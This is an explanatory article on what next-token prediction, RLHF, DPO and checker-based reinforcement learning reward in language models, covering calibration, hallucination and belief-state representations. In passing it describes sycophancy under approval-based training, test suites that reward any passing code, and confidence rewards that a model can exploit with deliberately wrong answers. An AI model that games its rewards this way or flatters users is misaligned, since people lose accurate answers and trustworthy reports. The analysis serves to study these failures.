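# What next-token prediction and RLHF select for in large language models

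## What pretraining and RLHF each score

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Pretraining teaches the network to predict a huge body of existing writing, which produces the base model. Further training turns the base model into something that answers questions and follows instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer.

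Pretraining and RLHF both score a model's outputs, regardless of how the network computed them. Pretraining scores how much probability the model gave the actual next token, and RLHF scores how much people would probably like an answer. Training still shapes the inside of the network, but researchers have to infer which internal structures it builds, favours or leaves untouched, partly from the scoring rules and partly from experiments on trained models.

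### Inside the network

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives typical sizes of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 1 to 20 trillion tokens for the training corpus. The model looks up a vector for each token (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3). That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result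 by the sum of the results.

The weights are the numbers in these operations that training adjusts, using gradient descent. The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of zero, so the loss doesn't cause it to change.

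### The pretraining loss

The loss in pretraining is cross-entropy: the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/(n − 1)) · Σ log q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where q is the model's probability and the sum runs from t = 1 to n − 1. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, arrives at the same quantity by asking how probable the model makes a whole sentence. That probability is a product with one factor per token, and it is absurdly small. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives something to minimise. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would pay 10.37 nats on each one (the nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms).

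In a text of 1,000 tokens, the model makes 999 predictions, and the pretraining loss includes a term for each. Attention carries information forward, so the vector at one position also affects the loss at later positions, and gradients flow back along the same paths.

Suppose that after some stretch of text the next token follows a true distribution p. The expected loss at that point splits exactly in two:

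−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends on the text alone. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from text to model, which is zero when the model's distribution equals the true one and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the entropy is the lowest value the loss can reach. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes this limit to information that matters for the output but is missing from the input. A bigger model cannot supply that information, though a fuller prompt or a retrieved document sometimes can.

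Take a context after which one token follows 70% of the time and another 30%. Four possible predictions cost the following on average.

| Prediction | Average cost (nats) | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

Even the perfect forecast has an average loss of 0.611 nats. The 90/10 forecast gives the more likely token the higher probability, but its average loss is worse than a 50/50 forecast's because it loses 2.303 nats whenever the less likely token appears. Reporting the true frequencies minimises the average loss, so the loss favours calibration, at least for single tokens. A model is calibrated when the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are right.

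A loss of 0.765 could come from a poor forecast of this text or from a perfect forecast of a less predictable one, so the loss alone is not enough to judge the forecast. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about real corpora, where separating the entropy from the excess requires an outside estimate from people of how predictable the text is.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, derives the gradient on the output scores from the softmax. It is the predicted probability minus one for the token that actually came next, and the predicted probability itself for every other token. With a 90/10 forecast, the gradient on the favourite's score is −0.1 when the favourite comes next and +0.9 when the other token does. If the true probabilities are 70/30, the average gradient is +0.2, which is the predicted probability minus the true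 one, so gradient descent lowers the score. When the forecast is also 70/30, the average is zero. Individual tokens still produce gradients of −0.3 or +0.7, and Teoh notes that neither scale nor longer training removes this sampling noise.

Many current models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 in Teoh's list, are also trained with extra output heads that predict tokens further ahead. These heads add cross-entropy terms against the same text, and each term splits into entropy and divergence in the same way.

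### From comparisons to a reward

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the recipe that made RLHF standard.

A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers as demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. This step still uses the next-token prediction loss, but on a smaller and better-chosen set of texts.

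Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They built it from the fine-tuned language model by removing the output matrix and training the rest to produce a single number.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

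P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance for each answer, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is cross-entropy again, this time on the labeller's choice. Where labellers split 70 to 30 over a pair, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

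Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with about 70% accuracy. So the score summarises the divided opinion of a particular group. It also has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

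The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored lower. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained this way, to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

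*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cross-entropy gradient used in pretraining equals a reinforcement-learning gradient in which each episode lasts one token. The token in the human text receives a reward of one divided by its predicted probability, and all other tokens receive zero. The others lose probability only because the total must stay at one. RLHF differs in that the model writes the whole answer itself, and the reward model gives that answer a single score.

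### The KL penalty and the best attainable model

Maximising reward alone would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the model it started from. Write π(y | x) for the probability of the whole answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the starting model, which here is the one that came out of the demonstration step. The objective is to maximise

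E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with β setting the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation of the optimum, which takes only a few lines. The divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own answers, so for one prompt the objective equals

−β · E[log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β)))]

The product π₀ · exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), makes it a proper distribution:

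π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this substitution the objective becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β · log Z(x)

The term with Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are the same. The best attainable model is therefore π⋆, the starting distribution with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, with rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × e² = 2.96, and dividing by their total gives the second answer a probability of 83%. The objective value of this distribution is 0.634. Always giving the second answer would score 0.542, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.458, and staying at 60/40 would score 0.4. With β = 1, the second answer's probability would rise only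 to 64%, while with β = 0.1 it would rise above 99.9%.

Pretraining and RLHF measure KL divergence in opposite directions. Pretraining measures it from text to model, so giving almost no probability to something people write incurs an extremely large penalty. RLHF measures it from the trained model to the starting one, so dropping an answer altogether incurs only a modest, finite penalty. This is one reason preference training can narrow the variety of what a model produces.

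### Reaching the same optimum from pairs

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also runs backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

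−log σ(β · log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

The worked example confirms the equivalence. At 83% and 17%, the bracket is 0.5 × (0.73 + 1.27) = 1, which equals the gap between the two rewards.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The weighting turned out to be necessary, because a model trained without it collapsed into repeating the word "when" on summarisation prompts.

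In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if there are enough comparisons, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network can represent any distribution. Real training runs meet none of these conditions fully, and DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while RLHF keeps sampling new ones. But when reasoning about which outputs the data favour, it makes sense to group the two methods as preference training.

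### Rewards from a checker

Leading models now also go through a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Krishnamurthy lists it with RLHF among the steps that turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The amount may well grow with scale. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

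In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned network that estimates what people would prefer. On a checkable task, it comes from a fixed program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and that the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Under such a rule, a wrong answer gets no credit for being appealing. Krishnamurthy credits checkers with preventing models from exploiting quirks of a learned reward, but this holds only as far as the checker is sound, because a test suite rewards any code that passes its tests. A correct final answer also earns the same reward when the working behind it is faulty.

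### What no term in the formulas refers to

Neither the cross-entropy loss nor the RLHF objective includes a term for truth. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model that fits human writing should assert it about half the time, which nobody wants from an assistant. RLHF scores a claim by labellers' approval instead of its frequency, so it favours truth to the extent that labellers recognise and reward it. This can reduce fabrication considerably. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But relying on approval also leaves room for sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's belief even when it is false.

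The score also doesn't depend on why a model gives an answer, so two models that give it with the same probability get the same score. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate honesty, which requires comparing what a model asserts with what it believes. They had no way to read the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

Neither formula constrains the network's internal form. Multiplying the last vector of the residual stream by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by the inverse, changes the numbers inside the network but leaves every output probability, and hence the loss, the same. The KL penalty doesn't constrain internal form either, because it also compares output distributions. Which of many equally good networks training reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the architecture and optimiser to reach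 some of these solutions rather than others.

Both scores are averages over training data, so neither directly measures behaviour on other inputs. Training still changes that behaviour because the model uses the same weights for every input. Over 96% of the data for InstructGPT was English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Preference training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard language tests, including translation from French, though mixing pretraining updates back in recovered most of the loss.

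### Four questions for any internal structure

A structure is *selected for* when training makes it more likely because it lowers the loss or raises the reward. It is a *by-product* when training produces it even though the objective does not reward it. It is *left alone* when training neither strengthens nor removes it, because changing it would not alter the score on the training data. This last label needs evidence, because the InstructGPT results show that a skill that the reward does not measure can still decay when training changes the weights it depends on for some other purpose.

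A structure in the model improves the pretraining score only if it lowers the average loss across tokens. A structure that reduces the loss by a nat on one token in a million lowers the average by only a millionth of a nat, and it needs weights that could otherwise be used for structures that help in every sentence.

*Is there a substitute that is easier for training to find?* The solution that is easiest to find may not be the smallest or simplest. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to find the parity of a string of bits (the product of a list of plus and minus ones). Some training examples gave only the result, and others worked through it one bit at a time. Even a shallow transformer has the capacity to compute parity in a single step. On 50-bit strings, the transformers did not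 learn the single-step solution in millions of examples, but they quickly learned the step-by-step method.

A structure can be useful when complete and still never arise, if no small change to the weights on the way there lowers the loss. Part of the training signal is also lost when the gradient passes back through the output matrix, which compresses one entry for each token in the vocabulary into a vector of only a few thousand numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this compression discards most of the signal. Reinforcement learning adds another restriction, because only answers that the model samples receive a reward. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will in practice never be sampled, however well it would have scored.

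The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by some factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. For InstructGPT, the stages after pretraining used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, according to figures Türkoğlu cites. Both facts are reasons to check the base model for a structure before attributing it to preference training.

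The parity experiment shows how large a change reweighting alone can produce. In one version, a quarter of the training examples showed the working. After pretraining, the model wrote out correct working about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, so its most likely answer was no better than chance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in some runs rewarding only the final result. Because guesses were right only half the time, 40% of the model's correct answers contained working. Training on those correct answers raises the share of all answers with working from 25% to 40%, and the next round raises it to 57%. Accuracy soon reached 100%. The result shows that amplifying an existing skill can look like the sudden arrival of a new one. Tsilivis and colleagues had put the step-by-step examples into the pretraining data themselves, but for a model trained on the open web,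 researchers still have to check whether the skill was present before reinforcement learning.

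## Confidence that matches accuracy

Cross-entropy favours calibration for single tokens, but someone who asks a model a question wants its confidence in the whole answer to be calibrated. If a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 70% confidence, about 700 of them should be right.

| Confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
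| 40% | 300 | 120 | 40% |

This model is overconfident on the middle 300 questions and calibrated on the rest. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions. Here it is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, which would be 68% for all 1,000 questions.

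Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, or from the number it gives when asked how confident it is. These measures can give conflicting results, and training affects them differently.

### Why the pretraining loss favours calibrated answers

Suppose that on the middle 300 questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, counting every way of phrasing it, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each phrasing by 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one, would lower the 70% to 60% and reduce the average loss per answer by 0.023 nats. Pretraining minimises this loss, since the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect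 pretraining to make improvements this simple.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. This is because, for questions on which the model has the same confidence, the slope of the loss under the rescaling equals the confidence minus the accuracy, which is zero only when the two match.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find the adjustment. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so a model that should make Paris less likely has to change its probabilities before it writes the first token. It can do this easily only if it can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up at each answer. This doesn't require information about which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had running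 estimates of which answer the model would end up giving. It is still an assumption, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Preference training and other reinforcement learning can break calibration, because they don't minimise cross-entropy. Writing out reasoning first can break it even in a base model, because the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

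The researchers tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematical and factual questions. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the responses gave it.

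In another experiment, researchers tested the condition itself by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Across five model sizes and three response styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted the answers well. Most of the failures involved written reasoning. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation over 15 configurations. Even if an add-on can learn to predict the answers, the base model may not already do so.

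Next-token prediction selects for calibration, at least on questions that resemble the training text, because miscalibration raises the loss, though Nakkiran and colleagues call calibration a by-product. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration on a test built from common misconceptions. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. Image classifiers often train on the same kind of loss and can still be badly overconfident. The researchers attribute this to developers who keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise.

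When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the cross-entropy loss scores those tokens against what people wrote in similar places, whether or not the answer was right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.53.

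### What later training does

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which included RLHF. On part of a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, they matched significantly less well. Developers have since largely stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration, so the newer evidence comes mostly from smaller open models.

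Nakkiran and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison for preference training, using three models of one lineage. Two of them, the base Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, were trained on cross-entropy. The third was also trained with DPO and was much worse calibrated than the other two. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not have to destroy its calibration.

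Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Damani and colleagues trained their base model this way on HotpotQA and measured the confidence it stated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured confidence by the probability of the whole response. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model on HotpotQA and measured confidence by the agreement between samples. The table shows values before and after training.

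| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 |
| Yu and colleagues, four sets of questions | 41.6% → 44.9% | 0.173 → 0.186 |

ECE can fall because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. A model that is always 98% confident has a gap of 49 points at 49% accuracy and 38 points at 60%. In the mathematics experiment, average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ordinary ECE also rose on the six datasets where accuracy barely changed. But in two other model families that Yu and colleagues trained, average ECE changed by no more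 than 0.005.

### Why rewarding the better answer produces overconfidence

Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. Now pay one point for a correct answer. If the model gives A with probability a, it earns

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

on average. The best choice is a = 1, which earns 0.6, while the 60/40 split that cross-entropy favours earns only 0.52. A learned reward has the same effect, because the average reward is always a straight-line function of the answer probabilities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that maximising expected reward can concentrate a model on single outputs, which is also one source of the loss of variety in models' answers.

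The KL penalty limits how far training shifts probability toward the higher-reward answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to shift it. Suppose a calibrated starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty gives A a probability of 65%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

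This helps someone who wants a single answer, because the model gives the likelier one more often. But its probabilities no longer show how likely that answer is to be right. A correctness reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states separately, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

### Why a calibrated predictor makes factual errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model that fits text well enough to be calibrated must produce some plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors.

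If the training text never gives a person's birthday and the model has no other clues to it, a model that has learned how people write about birthdays spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. This forecast is calibrated, since each date gets a probability of 1/365 and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But when the model samples a date from this distribution, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by writing "I don't know" more often than the training text does in such places, but that would raise the loss.

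The general result links writing to classifying. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Then give a classifier a mixture, half of it training text and half errors picked at random, and have it sort one from the other. A language model can do this job if the classifier accepts every text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In that case

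err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes an error and err_class is the classifier's error rate. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own texts pass the threshold and how often training texts do.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistakes, accepting errors and rejecting training texts. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the model's probability of writing one of those accepted errors. The share of training texts it rejects is at most δ higher than the share of the model's own texts it rejects. Those rejected model texts are either errors or valid texts, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding the share of errors accepted to the share of training texts rejected gives twice the classifier's error rate, and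 rearranging gives the bound.

For the unseen birthday, every date has a probability just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. The bound then implies that the model's error rate is at least 99.725%, and the true rate is 99.726%.

The term δ measures miscalibration. If the model's texts pass the threshold too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, and δ is the size of the loss's slope under that rescaling. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small. A model that always writes "I don't know" escapes the bound only because its δ is large.

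For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. It doesn't mean that the model fails on the particular facts it saw once. The exact guarantee includes a correction that shrinks slowly with more data. The correction lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20% to below 8% with a million training examples, and to about 19% with a billion.

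*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of this framework, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that could occur in the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version answers this objection by separating valid texts from errors, but still assumes that all training text is valid. According to the 2025 version, mistakes in real training data should push error rates higher.

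The bound requires the model's text to match the training text, so it doesn't show that honesty and accuracy conflict. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it can't recall a birthday fails to match that text, but its confidence can still be accurate on the questions it does answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors.

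### Guessing under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after later training to how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and one can give partial credit for abstaining.

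Benchmark scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers select models and training methods that score well. It is hard to say how much of the problem this explains, since the paper doesn't measure it. The case is stronger for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the benchmark's scoring rule often serves as the training reward. It is weaker for RLHF, because labellers can prefer an honest "I don't know". RLHF reduced fabrication in InstructGPT, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* records large gains on a test of common misconceptions from the same post-training that damaged calibration.

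The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain.

### Rewards for honest confidence

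Training can also reward a model for accurate confidence. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method developed by Damani and colleagues, the model outputs a confidence c with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, with c equal to that probability.

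Without the point for correctness, this reward would favor deliberate errors. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.25 on average, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, a deliberate error scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, even with the point for correctness. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this problem and show that models can learn to exploit the others on practical datasets. They also prove that averaging the threshold penalties of Kalai and colleagues over many values of t gives a reward that avoids it. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

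On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the plain correctness reward, at almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which Damani and colleagues still consider high, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

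Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. On a 2024 mathematics competition, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the correctness reward, though over five benchmarks the difference was less than one point. They argue that confident responses are more often right, so lowering an overconfident model's confidence can make correct responses less likely. This is compatible with RLCR's theoretical guarantee, which describes the best attainable model and not the process of training towards it. Their own method rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. It scored 41.6% on the competition and reduced overconfidence about as much as RLCR did. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which trains on the gap between a model's prior expectation of success and the checker's result, also reports gains in accuracy and calibration, including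 on a multi-step assistant task.

Making a stated confidence more accurate doesn't necessarily make it stable. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence numbers models write tend to collapse to a few values. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer. They instead rewarded correct responses for agreeing in meaning with other samples for the same question, and wrong responses for disagreeing. The Llama model's average ECE fell from 0.173 before training to 0.108, and the other two model families also improved. However, the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% under the correctness reward alone.

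This semantic reward improves measured calibration without rewarding exact probabilities. For answers with chances of 60% and 40%, its average value (on a scale from 0 to 1) is again 0.4 + 0.2a, so always giving the likelier answer still maximises it. When every available answer is more likely wrong than right, the reward instead favours spreading guesses over several answers, and the resulting disagreement is a useful warning that any one of them is probably wrong.

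## Tracking the hidden process behind a text

Take two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly, and a model has to predict each toss. Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After two heads the odds are 2.56 to 1, so the chance that the coin is biased is 72%. The next toss lands heads with probability

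0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.716

The 72% is a belief state, a summary of the text so far that keeps all of the text's information about what will follow. Cross-entropy favours predictions that depend on this belief state. A model that always forecast a 65% chance of heads, which is right only for the first toss, would eventually have a loss about 0.05 nats per toss higher than a model whose forecasts reflected which coin was in play.

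In this game the hidden fact never changes. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state can change with every token, and the probabilities of the next state and the next token depend only on the current state. If someone swaps the coins with a 10% chance after each toss, recent tosses count for more than old ones, and a count of heads and tails is no longer enough. Write η for the row of probabilities over hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the matrix that gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After token x, the belief becomes

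η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The divisor makes the probabilities sum to one. It is also the probability of x under the old belief, so the same calculation predicts the next token and updates the belief.

In ordinary text, the hidden state might include the topic, the writer's mood or the persona speaking. A reader has to infer these from the words.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. Because they knew each process, they could calculate the correct belief about its hidden state after every token. They then used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the residual-stream activations.

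Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The probabilities of the three states sum to one, so they define a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal. The regression found a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional final residual stream in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

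Regression can produce a shape that isn't in the data, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and examined the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model represents. The random–random–XOR process (RRXOR) makes it possible to tell them apart. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is 50/50 whatever the first was, but the belief still depends on the first bit because it helps determine the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many share the same next-token probabilities.

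For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the model's activations. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token probabilities explained only 31%.

The model therefore keeps distinctions that make no difference to the next token but help predict a later one, because gradients from the later token flow back through attention and can strengthen them. The last layer at each position feeds only the next prediction, so it can drop these distinctions. This fits the RRXOR result, where no single layer represented the beliefs well but the activations of all layers together did.

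The loss doesn't require the beliefs to take a linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear form in trained models is therefore a sign of inductive bias. Their experiment did not settle whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original experiment. The excess loss and the error in recovering the beliefs both fell smoothly. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the recovery error started rising at about 50 million steps and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact Bayesian belief for this process, so training may be settling on a close approximation.

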